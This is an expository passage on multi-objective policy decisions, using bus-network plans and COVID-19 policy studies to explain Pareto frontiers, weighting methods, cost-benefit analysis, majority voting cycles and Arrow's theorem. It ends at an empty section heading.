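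Comparisons between countries seemed to show no trade-off between saving lives and protecting the economy. Early in the pandemic, Our World in Data noted that the economies of the United States, Sweden, Denmark and Poland had all shrunk by around 8 to 9 per cent, although the United States and Sweden had recorded 5 to 10 times as many deaths per million as the other two. A World Bank paper, *Lives versus Livelihoods during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, observed that countries with high mortality often also had the largest falls in output. Actuaries Digital's *There is no clear economic trade-off for saving lives during the pandemic* (2023) found no strong relationship between excess deaths and economic growth in 39 countries.

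These comparisons are good evidence against the idea that countries with more deaths gained prosperity in return, but weak evidence about the frontier. A frontier describes the best that one country could do, and actual countries may fall short of their best by different amounts. If one town ran bus network F and a similar town ran B, boardings and coverage would rise together across the two towns, but the second town would still have to give up boardings to get more coverage than B provides. Countries also differ in wealth, age and luck, so they don't share one frontier.

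American states are easier to compare, and whether a trade-off between deaths and the economy appears there depends on the economic measure. Bollyky, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs*, adjusted death rates for age and illness and found no association between a state's deaths and its lost output. But states whose employment rate held up one percentage point better had, on average, 143 more deaths per 100,000 people, with an uncertainty range of 80 to 623. Restaurant closures were also associated with larger job losses. These are correlations across 50 states and Washington, DC, and the researchers don't claim causation.

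A later study, *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Irons and Raftery, 2025), suggests that the policies the states actually used were some distance inside the frontier. Irons and Raftery estimated how much each kind of restriction slowed the virus in 2020 and what it cost, including the future earnings that children lose when schools close. They then searched for the mix with the lowest total cost. Their totals include $4.47 million for each death, but a test for dominance must count deaths separately from other costs. The last column of the table therefore approximates the other costs per person by subtracting $4.47 million per death from the total and dividing the remainder by 331 million people.

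| Policy for 2020 | Deaths | Total cost per person | Cost per person without deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every restriction at full strength all year | 98,900 | $11,900 | $10,600 |
| Irons and Raftery's optimum | 179,700 | $5,800 | $3,400 |
| Policy actually used | 374,600 | $13,800 | $8,700 |
| Policy actually used, without school closures | 456,700 | $10,300 | $4,100 |
| No restrictions | 1,240,000 | $21,000 | $4,300 |

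The optimum dominates the three policies below it on both deaths and remaining cost. It combines steady use of masks, tests, contact tracing and distancing orders with workplace closures during surges and a normal school calendar. Full restrictions are undominated because they result in the fewest deaths, but each further death avoided costs almost $30 million.

The cost per life saved can mislead when both policies being compared are dominated, as in the two middle rows. Irons and Raftery estimate that school closures saved about 77,200 lives at a cost of $25.9 million each, but the optimum has fewer deaths than either row and no extra school closures. The $25.9 million figure therefore reflects a trade-off between children's education and other people's lives that a better policy would avoid.

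Irons and Raftery calculated the optimum from effects that nobody could have measured in March 2020. Their model also leaves out overloaded hospitals and the mental-health effects of lockdowns. The optimum was therefore available in a weaker sense than bus plan B is. Still, its advantage is large, with between 67,400 and 300,500 fewer deaths than under the actual policy.

Which countries the pandemic hurt most depends on how the objectives are weighed against each other. *Lives, Livelihoods, and Learning* (Decerf, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in 2020 and 2021 the average person in the world lost 19 days of life and spent 17 more days in poverty, and faces another 31 days of poverty because schools closed. Poor countries lost more than rich ones if losing a year of life is no worse than spending five years in poverty, but the order reverses if a year of life is valued highly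 enough.

### The balanced point

Kloumann and Tygert (2020) point out in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* that choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes is itself the question of fairness. Anyone who uses a rule to find the middle of the frontier is therefore answering that question implicitly, even though a plan near the middle can look neutral when people disagree about priorities.

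A common rule is to pick the plan closest to the ideal corner, an imaginary plan with the best available score on everything. For the buses that means 100,000 boardings and 90 per cent coverage. Boardings and percentages have different units, so the analyst first rescales each objective to run from 0, the worst score among the undominated plans, to 1, the best. On this scale D scores 0.40 for boardings and 0.85 for coverage, and its distance from the corner is

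√((1 − 0.40)² + (1 − 0.85)²) = 0.62.

C and B both come to about 0.67, and A and E to 1, so D wins.

Suppose that nobody wants E and the clerk deletes it from the list. D now has both the worst score for boardings (70,000, instead of E's 50,000) and the best for coverage (84 per cent, instead of E's 90). After rescaling, B is 0.65 from the corner, C is 0.84 and D is 1. B is now chosen because it is closest, although neither B nor D has changed and people's preferences about buses are the same.

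Rescaling the scores also weights the objectives. With E on the list, a range of 50,000 boardings counts the same as 40 percentage points of coverage, so a point is worth 1,250 boardings. Without E, 30,000 boardings count the same as 34 points, so a point is worth about 880. Moving from B to D gives up 1,100 boardings for each point of coverage gained, which lies between the two values. The distance formula adds another judgement by squaring the shortfalls, so one large shortfall counts for more than two small ones. If the analyst instead looks only at each plan's larger shortfall, C wins with E on the list. If the analyst keeps the original formula but measures each score as a percentage of the best available, B wins. These rules are all defensible, but they select three different networks.

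Another popular choice is the "knee", the point where the frontier bends most sharply, so that moving in either direction gives up a lot for a little. With C left out, the frontier bends at B and D. The sharper bend is at D on a chart where 1,000 boardings take up as much space as one point of coverage, but at B if the coverage axis is drawn at half that height. Comparing the trade-off rates on either side of each bend as a ratio avoids this problem, because the units cancel. The number of boardings given up for each extra point of coverage triples at D and only doubles at B, so by this measure D is the knee on any chart. But if E is removed, D becomes an end point with no bend, and the knee moves to B.

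The knee is useful to the council because D is the best plan at any constant exchange rate between 1,100 and 3,300 boardings per point, so members who disagree within that range can all support it. A member who would give up only 800 boardings per point has no reason to accept D just because the line bends there.

### How the display steers the choice

A council usually sees a chart or a short list, and whoever prepares it can influence the decision without changing any results. For example, moving from D to E loses 20,000 boardings, which takes up a fifth of an axis running from 0 to 100,000 but two fifths of one running from 50,000 to 100,000. The choice of unit also matters. Fu and colleagues' chart shows deaths as a percentage of the population, so the small step from 0.3% to 0.2% represents about 330,000 American deaths.

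Experiments suggest that people's choices also depend on which options they are shown. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people choosing between two products became more likely to pick one of them when the researchers added a third that was worse in every respect than that product but not than the other. The bus plans include two such decoys, F and G. Only B dominates F, so a slide comparing B, D and F could win votes for B. Only D dominates G, so replacing F with G on the slide could win votes for D. Itamar Simonson found in 1989 that people also tend to favour a middle option, so showing A, B and D could help B, while showing B, D and E could help D.

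Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that decoys worked when people read numerical ratings, but mostly failed when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. That finding offers councils little reassurance, because they mostly read numbers. But the experiments tested individuals making quick, low-stakes choices, and a council with staff and several meetings may be harder to sway.

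Defaults can have a larger effect. In an online experiment that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003, 82 per cent of people agreed to be organ donors when donation was the default, compared with 42 per cent when they had to opt in. A plan may gain a similar advantage if the analyst labels it "recommended", and the present network may gain one if the agenda lists it as "no change". The order in which members vote on the plans can also matter, as a later section explains.

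The method used to compute a frontier sometimes determines which policies appear on it. *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (Wan, Zhang and Song, 2020) presents a tool that finds the best Covid-19 policy for each of several weightings of infections against economic cost. For each policy, the tool shows officials the expected infections and economic cost, the range of likely outcomes and the action to take now. Showing the range is good practice because officials can see when two policies are too close to tell apart. But the tool relies on weighted sums, so officials would never see any policy on a part of the frontier that curves inward.

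Every display influences the choice, but an analyst can make that influence easier to spot. The analyst can give the council the full table of results beside the chart and state the trade-off in each move in plain units, such as boardings per point. The present network can appear on every slide, so that it doesn't act as a decoy on only some of them. The analyst can also prepare two versions with different scales and different short lists, and show each to half the staff before the meeting. If the halves favour different plans, the council should see both versions.

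## How one decision-maker picks a point

When one person or a council that agrees has the authority to choose, the simplest method is to look at the frontier and pick a policy. The chooser doesn't have to put numbers on their preferences and can consider factors that nobody measured. This works well for choosing among five bus plans. When there are thousands of undominated policies, or when officials must apply a rule to thousands of separate cases, the decision-maker has to state a preference in some general form that an analyst can use.

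### Choosing from a picture

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, used direct choice to find out what people would want from a programme of free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail, and some people miss theirs because they can't get there. To prevent the most absences on a fixed budget, the programme would offer rides where each dollar prevents the most absences, which favours people who live near the courthouse. The researchers estimated the effect of this policy from the records of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, assuming that everyone given a ride would attend. With a budget of about $80,000, it would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client but $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese residents tend to live farther away.

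They then asked 136 Americans about an imaginary district with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents live farther from court. A picture showed how many people would avoid jail at each division of the rides. The vast majority chose to give up some court appearances so that Black clients would get more rides. On average, Democrats and Republicans both wanted about half the rides to go to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party. The survey was small and the choices were hypothetical, but it suggests that ordinary people can read a frontier and pick a point on it.

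To turn such a choice into a rule for each new client, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues subtract a penalty from the appearance rate. The penalty is a weight λ times the gap, in dollars, between average spending on a group and average spending on everyone. If λ is 0.004, a gap of one dollar for one group counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients. In simulations with one of their learning methods, this weight left spending on Vietnamese clients $2.21 below the $5 average, compared with $3.36 below when λ was zero. Few officials could say whether they prefer a λ of 0.004 or 0.008, so it makes sense for them to choose a point first and have the analyst calculate the λ that produces it. But they may not be free to use that λ, because American law often forbids agencies to allocate resources by race.

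### Minimum levels and strict priority

A decision-maker who can't name the best policy may still know which ones are unacceptable. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (British civil service's Government Analysis Function, 2024) suggests using minimum levels to screen out options before any weighing, since a weighted score lets good performance on one criterion make up for poor performance on another. Minimums of 60,000 boardings and 60 per cent coverage would leave the council with plans B, C and D. Minimums of 75,000 and 75 per cent would leave no plans. The council could start low and raise its minimums until one plan remained, but it would end with D if it raised coverage first and B if it raised boardings first.

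Under strict priority, which economists call lexicographic preference, the decision-maker ranks the objectives and uses the second only to break ties on the first. If coverage comes first, the council must choose E. It would give up 20,000 boardings to raise coverage from D's 84 per cent to E's 90, and would do so even for a gain of a tenth of a percentage point. Exact ties are rare, so the second objective hardly ever matters. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, adds that philosophers who give rights strict priority seldom explain which right should win when two conflict, and often treat a policy as either just or unjust, with no degrees in between.

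Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a milder version for programmes that affect two groups. The decision-maker first discards every policy that another one dominates on each group's average welfare, then picks the least unfair policy that remains. They take this order from the medical maxim "first do no harm". If fairness came first and meant equal gains for both groups, the decision-maker could satisfy it by helping neither group.

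They tried this on data from a North American programme that trains student entrepreneurs. There were 335 applicants, 26 per cent of them women, and a policy could select at most 150. The outcome was whether an applicant went on to work in the start-up.

| How the planner chooses | Women working in start-up (%) | Men working in start-up (%) | Weight on women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall average | 37.6 | 27.2 | 0.27 |
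| Undominated policy with the smallest gap in selection rates | 43.3 | 20.8 | 0.92 |
| Highest average, ignoring gender, with women gaining at least as much as men | 33.1 | 26.5 | 0.27 |

The last policy includes a fairness requirement, yet both women and men do worse under it than under the first. This supports Viviano and Bradic's case for removing dominated policies before considering fairness, at least where the law allows a planner to take gender into account.

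Viviano and Bradic also count it as an advantage that nobody has to defend a weight for each group, because the weights follow from the chosen measure of fairness. But the decision-maker still trades one group's results for another's. In a pool of this size, moving from the first policy to the second means about 5 more women and 16 fewer men working in start-ups. When they measured unfairness by envy between the groups instead, their method chose the same policy as maximizing the average would. A planner might accept either result, but should see both before adopting a measure.

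### Value functions and swing weights

Minimum levels and strict priority take no account of how much an improvement matters. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's multi-attribute value theory, from 1976, is an attempt to measure this. Each objective gets a value function v, which runs from 0 at the worst level under consideration to 1 at the best, and the total value of policy x is

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + … + wₚvₚ(x),

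where the weights w add up to 1. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe the usual questions for finding the functions and the weights.

To find the value function for coverage, the analyst asks the council for a midvalue between 50 and 90 per cent. This is the level at which the council would give up as many boardings to get from 50 per cent to the midvalue as to get from the midvalue to 90. If the midvalue is 70, the function can be a straight line. If it is 64, the council cares as much about the first 14 points as about the last 26. With equal weights and a straight line for boardings, a midvalue of 70 makes D the best plan, by 0.63 to 0.60 for B, while a midvalue of 64 makes B the best, by 0.67 to 0.64 for D. A council that cared intensely about getting from 64 to 70 per cent, perhaps because a grant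 depended on it, could choose C, which no weighted sum of the raw scores can select.

To find the weights, the analyst describes a network with the worst levels of both objectives, 50,000 boardings and 50 per cent coverage, and asks which of the two the council would rather raise to its best level. This is a choice between plans A and E. Suppose the council prefers A. The analyst then reduces A's boardings until the council finds A no better than E. If that happens at 90,000, the council values a gain of 40,000 boardings as much as a gain of 40 points of coverage. A point of coverage is therefore worth 1,000 boardings and, with straight-line value functions, the best plan is B. If it had happened at any figure above 94,000, the best plan would have been D.

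A small error in the answer can therefore change the decision. One predictable error is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the number one starts from. If the analyst starts at 50,000 boardings and works upwards, a council whose considered answer is 96,000 might stop at 92,000. Sun and colleagues tested 336 people on a choice between apartments and found that anchoring significantly affected the weights. They reduced the bias by comparing each attribute with both the least important and the most important one. With only two objectives these are the same comparison, so the council would need another check, such as answering from both a low and a high starting point.

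Adding up values also assumes that an extra point of coverage is worth the same no matter how many people ride. If council members keep saying that its worth depends on ridership, the analyst may need to redefine the objectives or use a more complicated formula.

Swing weighting is a quicker way to get the same information. The British Treasury describes it in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). On each criterion, participants score the worst option 0 and the best 100. They then give a weight of 100 to the criterion on which the swing from worst to best matters most and weight the others relative to it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The Treasury warns against weighting criteria by their general importance. A family buying a car may care more about safety than anything else, but if all the cars on its list are about equally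 safe, safety should count for little in the choice.

In the Treasury's example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5, and a modest change in the weights puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. But C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the next. If 40 is correct, C scores 68.5 under the first weights and 75 under the second, and A beats it in both cases. Groups should therefore check the scores as carefully as the weights.

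### Equal weights

Giving every objective the same weight raises the same questions, because the effect of equal weights depends on the scales somebody chooses. On the worst-to-best scales used earlier to find a balanced plan, equal weights make a point of coverage worth 1,250 boardings if plan E is on the list and about 880 if it is not. The table gives each plan's total out of 100.

| Plan | Equal weights, E on the list | Equal weights, E deleted | Corrected weights, E deleted |
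|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0 | 50.0 | 41.4 |
| B | 59.5 | 57.3 | 54.5 |
| C | 53.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| D | 62.5 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| E | 50.0 | | |

As with the distance rule, deleting E changes the winner from D to B. To keep a point of coverage worth 1,250 boardings, the council has to change the weights in proportion to the ranges. The coverage range shrinks from 40 points to 34 and the boardings range from 50,000 to 30,000, so the weight on coverage should rise from 0.50 to 0.59. Raising it to 0.55 would not quite restore D.

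When attribute ranges change, people usually adjust their weights too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that their subjects changed their weights less than the theory requires. Their average adjustment was 0.34 on an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none, according to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Of the eight studies Monat collected, one reported relatively high sensitivity to ranges, but most found it weak or absent. In another of the eight, people ignored the range in five of six experiments.

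The type of question makes a large difference. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods. Monat reports that the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 with trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation was that people pay more attention to the ranges when a question makes them compare an amount of one thing with an amount of another.

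Monat shows how badly the simplest method can distort a choice. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 is choosing among three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. After rescaling, the cheapest car scores 7 out of 10 and the others score 4.1 and 3. The cheapest car wins because it saves the buyer $100 or $200, although it is no better than either of the others on fuel economy, performance or style.

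Monat concludes that people have stable ideas of importance and that analysts should adapt the scales to suit them. The decision-maker would set the ends of each scale from experience, regardless of which options are on the list. This solves the problem with plan E, because deleting a plan no longer moves the scale, but the result still depends on the ends chosen. If both bus scales start at zero and end at 100,000 boardings and 100 per cent coverage, equal weights make a percentage point of coverage worth 1,000 boardings, and plan B wins. If the boardings scale ends at 120,000, a point is worth 1,200 boardings and plan D wins. Asking directly how many boardings a point is worth seems safer, because the council can then see what it is deciding.

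### Weights from comparisons

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, sets weights by comparing objectives two at a time. Suppose the council adds a third objective, keeping existing passengers' routes unchanged. It judges boardings to be twice as important as coverage and five times as important as unchanged routes, and coverage to be three times as important as unchanged routes. Each entry in the table is the ratio of the row objective's importance to the column objective's.

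| | Boardings | Coverage | Unchanged routes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boardings | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Unchanged routes | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.11 |

With three objectives, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of its row. For boardings, that is the cube root of 10, or 2.15. For larger tables, Saaty used the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights here. The judgements are slightly inconsistent, because two times three is six but the council answered five. The third comparison lets the analyst notice a contradiction and ask again. But "how much more important is coverage than boardings?" has no clear answer until somebody specifies the amount of each, so this method is also prone to the range problem.

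A choice experiment avoids that problem by asking people to choose between complete results. A council member who prefers D to B must value a point of coverage at more than 1,100 boardings. If the same member prefers D to an imaginary network with 60,000 boardings and 89 per cent coverage, the value must be below 2,000. More questions narrow the range. Real answers are seldom perfectly consistent, so analysts usually assume that the chance of choosing one option over another is

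1 / (1 + e^−(bΔ₁ + cΔ₂)),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are its advantages in boardings and coverage. They find the b and c that best fit the answers, and c/b is the number of boardings that a point is worth. A survey about priorities for donor lungs, which a later section describes, also relied on comparisons in pairs.

Britain already makes large spending decisions with numbers from hypothetical choices. Manski describes how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, uses the public's average valuations of states of health, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. Researchers can ask about situations nobody has faced, but they have to assume that people understand the scenarios as intended and would choose the same way in reality.

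Analysts can also infer weights from decisions that the body has already made. If the council picked B when A, C, D and E were all available, and it values coverage at a constant rate, a point of coverage must be worth between about 570 and 1,100 boardings. The advantage of this method is that it relies on what officials actually did. But no positive weights could explain choosing C, or choosing F over B. A council that made either choice may have made a mistake, cared about something missing from the list, or never seen the better plan. Different preferences can also produce the same behaviour. Manski doubts that economists can evaluate income taxes credibly, partly because decades of data on how much people work have not revealed how they value leisure against income. Inferred weights are probably most useful for asking the council whether it would make the same trade again, such as giving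 up 900 boardings for a point of coverage.

### Cost-benefit analysis

In cost-benefit analysis, the weights come from what people would pay. Suppose passengers value a boarding at £2, and residents of the outlying estates would together pay £2,000 a day for each extra point of coverage. A point is then worth 1,000 boardings. Moving from B to D would lose £44,000 a day in boardings and gain £40,000 in coverage, so the council should stay at B.

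The justification comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. Under their test, a change is an improvement if the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' incomes. The government could have taxed the gainers to compensate the landlords, and everyone would still have had cheaper bread. Hicks hoped the test would make welfare economics "immune from positivist criticism" (quoted in Munda 2014, *"Economic democracy", political democracy and evaluation frameworks*), meaning that economists could recommend policies without making value judgements.

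The test uses willingness to pay to measure how strongly people feel, whereas a vote counts a mild preference and a desperate need equally. Officials can also apply the same prices to many decisions without holding a referendum on each. The British Treasury requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final shortlist, and allows weighted criteria only earlier, when officials are narrowing a long list of options.

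The main objection is that rich people can pay more. Suppose an extra pound raises person i's welfare by mᵢ, and a policy would raise it by a small amount gᵢ. They would pay about gᵢ/mᵢ for the policy, so adding up payments gives each person's welfare a weight of 1/mᵢ. An extra pound usually matters less to the rich, so their welfare counts for more. In the bus example, if the estates' residents earn two-thirds as much as the passengers, and the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, an extra pound matters 1.5 times as much to the residents. Adjusting for this makes the coverage gained by moving to D worth £60,000, and D beats B.

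Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who accept that the method could recommend moving police from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones. They still defend it, because a policy with positive net benefits could leave everyone better off if the government redistributed the gains, and they recommend a separate study of fairness. Manski replies that they never explain how to combine the two. Their defence is convincing when a government compensates the losers or would otherwise correct the distribution through taxes, but if it does neither, the losers remain worse off. Taxes also have drawbacks, because they can change how much people work. Munda points to a harsher consequence, which is that companies have a reason to put dangerous plants in poor countries because compensation is low where victims are poor.

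An analyst can answer the objection with a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one score. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know what their position in society would be would choose the policy with the highest total welfare. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a similar choice and, on Manski's reading, concluded that people would maximise the welfare of the worst-off. If one policy gives two residents welfare of 12 and 5, and another gives them 8 and 7, Harsanyi's rule favours the first and Rawls's the second. Manski doubts that everyone would agree to either rule. Choosing between them is a value judgement of the kind that Hicks had hoped to avoid.

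### Values without a common scale

Some people object to any such number. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, favours explicit weights because they make officials reveal their trade-offs. But he reports that participants in one case refused to accept that a single phrase or number could describe effects such as social impacts. Munda thinks that societies contain many legitimate values, and that the prices people pay as consumers can't measure what they want as citizens.

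The philosopher Joseph Raz gave this objection a precise form in 1986. Suppose a council member has thought hard about B and D and finds neither better. If the two were equal, one more boarding on D would make it better than B. Yet the member may feel just as undecided after D gains 100 boardings. If so, B and D were not equal, and no single scale can represent how this member compares them. A defender of weights might reply that the member is merely unsure what the weights are, and introspection can't easily settle which view is right.

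The usual reply is correct that the council has to choose and that any choice implies an exchange rate, but one choice gives only an upper or lower limit on that rate. Choosing B over D, for example, means treating a point of coverage as worth less than 1,100 boardings. This describes what the council did and doesn't establish what coverage is worth. A council that tossed a coin would also imply a rate. If a council refused on principle to cut off an estate, its choice would imply one too, but an observer could infer only that the gain on offer was not enough.

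The reply is stronger when the same body makes many similar decisions. Suppose the council gives up 500 boardings for an extra point of coverage in the north of the town, and 2,000 for an extra point in the south. It could provide one more point in the north and one fewer in the south, keeping total coverage the same and gaining 1,500 boardings. Its two decisions are therefore dominated when taken together, even if each looked reasonable alone, and the council can see this without knowing how many boardings a point of coverage is worth. But the argument works only if points in the north and south are interchangeable. If the southern estate has the town's only dialysis clinic, the council may have good reason to give up more boardings for coverage there, and its objectives left out access to the clinic.

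## How many people pick a point: voting, bargaining and deliberation

The methods for a single decision-maker start from one set of preferences, but a council whose members disagree has several, and an electorate may have millions. People who want different points on the frontier can vote on the plans, combine their preferences into one score, or bargain. They can also talk first, hoping that fewer of them will disagree. Voting works much better with two objectives than with three.

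### The median member

Suppose five council members would give up at most 400, 800, 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 boardings to gain a point of coverage. Leaving plan C aside for now, their favourites are A, B, B, D and E, respectively. B beats every other plan in a head-to-head vote. The last four members prefer B to A, the first three prefer B to D, and the first four prefer B to E.

The economist Duncan Black proved a general version of this in 1948. In *Duncan Black*, Vlek describes the committee Black imagined, which puts each motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that always gets a simple majority. Suppose the motions lie along a line and members have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite and likes motions less the further they lie from it on either side. Then the median member's favourite wins. If a rival motion lies to its left, the median member and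 everyone with a favourite further right form a majority against the rival. The same argument applies to a rival on its right.

With two objectives, the frontier is a line of this kind, and if it bulges outward, most reasonable preferences along it are single-peaked. Suppose P, R and Q are three points on it, in that order. Because of the bulge, R is at least as good on both objectives as some average of P and Q. A member who never considers an average of two results worse than both of them therefore can't consider R worse than both P and Q. This means the member's satisfaction can't fall and then rise again along the frontier.

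Members also gain nothing by exaggerating. If the fifth member claimed to value a point at 40,000 boardings, the median would still be 1,000. But the result doesn't reflect how strongly members feel. B beats D by three votes to two even if the three hardly care and the two can't get to work without the extra stops.

### What a dent does

Putting C back on the ballot creates a dent in the frontier. A member who weights the two objectives equally scores plans A to E at 75, 78, 74, 77 and 70. These scores have two peaks, at B and D, so Black's result no longer applies.

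Majority voting may still work even if the frontier has a dent. If every member values each unit of coverage at a constant number of boardings, then for any two plans there is a cut-off value. Members above it vote for the plan with more coverage, and members below it vote for the other. The median member is always on the winning side, so that member's favourite plan wins. This can fail when a member has a more complicated view, as the second of these three members does.

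| Member | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Values a point of coverage at 400 boardings | A, B, C, D, E |
| Wants at least 75,000 boardings and 70 per cent coverage, and failing that as much coverage as possible | C, E, D, B, A |
| Values a point of coverage at 1,500 boardings | D, B, E, C, A |

B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B, each by two votes to one. A and E lose to all three, so no plan beats all the others. Without C on the ballot, D would have won.

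### Three objectives

With three objectives, the frontier is usually a surface, and even simple preferences can produce a majority cycle, for example when each of three members cares about only one objective.

| Plan | First member's objective | Second member's objective | Third member's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Y beats X with the votes of the second and third members, Z beats Y with those of the first and third, and X beats Z with those of the first and second. Morreau, in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that preferences like these are not single-peaked under any ordering of the plans. Whichever plan goes in the middle is somebody's last choice, which single-peaked preferences don't allow.

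The person who sets the agenda can exploit this. If the council votes on two of X, Y and Z and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins. With a longer agenda, the council could move by majority vote from X to Y, then to Z, and then to W, even though all three members prefer X to W. In the last vote, the first and second members choose W over Z.

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when policies can vary in more than one dimension, a plan that no majority wants to change usually requires an unlikely balance of preferences. In the standard case, one member's favourite policy must lie exactly between those of the others, which pair off on opposite sides. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that without such a balance, virtually all policies generally belong to one cycle of majority votes. The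 proof assumes only that preferences vary continuously and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. An agenda-setter can then use a series of majority votes to move from almost any policy to almost any other, and McKelvey notes that the final policy can be Pareto-dominated, as W is.

### Limits on agenda power

These theorems show that a path of votes exists, but not that a real council would follow it. Members who look ahead can block some paths. Suppose the council votes on X against Y, then on the winner against Z. The second member likes Y best and Z least, but can see that Y would lose to Z. So the second member votes for X in the first round, and X goes on to beat Z.

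The agenda-setter still has power when voters look ahead. If the agenda continues with a final vote against W, a vote for Z becomes in effect a vote for W, because W would beat Z. Y can therefore survive the second round, and it goes on to win overall. Adding W, which nobody would choose over X, has changed the result from X to Y. This is a practical reason to strike dominated plans before a vote, although doing so leaves the cycle among X, Y and Z, which are all undominated.

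In 1980, the political scientist Nicholas Miller described a set of policies that such votes are likely to reach. One policy "covers" another if it beats that policy and everything that policy beats. Here X covers W, because X beats W and also beats Z, the only plan that W beats. The uncovered set consists of the policies that nothing covers, in this case X, Y and Z. It never includes a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative, and under common agendas, members who look ahead choose a policy from it.

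An agenda-setter also has less power when members judge a proposal by its distance from their favourite policy. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find that votes among such members move policy towards the centre much more easily than away from it. An agenda-setter who wanted an extreme policy might need a long series of votes, and each step would have to look reasonable to a majority at the time. Plausible agendas therefore probably end somewhere central.

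Councils can also change the rules to vote on one dimension at a time, an arrangement Shepsle (1979) considered in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. For example, a council could first settle the bus budget and then choose from the frontier for that budget, so that each vote is along a line and has a median. Whoever decides how to divide the question then gains some of the power the agenda-setter loses.

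Another rule requires more than a bare majority for change. Suppose members use weighted sums and their weights are spread evenly over a convex region. With three objectives, no rival can then win more than five-ninths of the vote against the favourite of someone with the average weights. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which the average voter's favourite is unbeatable in any number of dimensions if change requires 64 per cent of the vote. Those conditions fail for the three members above, who sit at three extremes with nobody in between, and each of X, Y and Z loses to another by 67 per cent to 33. A 64 per cent threshold also lets just over a third of members keep a bad status quo that they like.

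Some political theorists don't regard cycles as a serious fault. *Complexities of Majority Voting* argues that cycles may even make majority rule less of a problem, because several different majorities exist and no single group has to win every time. This may be reassuring in a legislature that meets every week, but it is less so for a decision that a town makes once in twenty years.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

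Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other procedure could do better. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), the answer concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of the options, possibly with ties, and derive a collective preference from these. If there are more than two options and a finite number of people, no procedure can meet all five of these conditions:

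- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a ranking, which may have ties but never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** when everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the collective's, whatever the others want.
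- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The theorem still applies after a frontier is computed, because members could reasonably rank the five undominated bus plans in any of the 120 possible orders without ties.

The theorem rules out a procedure that guarantees a consistent ranking whatever the members' preferences. A council can still make a choice, and majorities do not always cycle. With two objectives and an outward-bulging frontier, people are likely to hold only some of the possible rankings, so the first condition is stronger than the council needs. Majority voting meets the other four when the number of members is odd and their preferences are single-peaked.

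A council could also weaken one of the other conditions by allowing collective ties to be inconsistent while keeping strict preferences consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof by Allan Gibbard that this adds only oligarchies, in which a fixed group decides whenever it is unanimous and each of its members has a veto.

Giving up independence is more common. Under the Borda count, each member gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second and so on. For the three members who voted in a cycle over the bus plans, B, C and D tie on 7 points. If the second member moves D above E, D gets 8 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about how B, C and D compare. A defender could reasonably argue that the council learns something about how much that member likes D from seeing it ranked above E. But the rule also gives the member a reason to rank E dishonestly.

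### Averaging weights and adding up welfare

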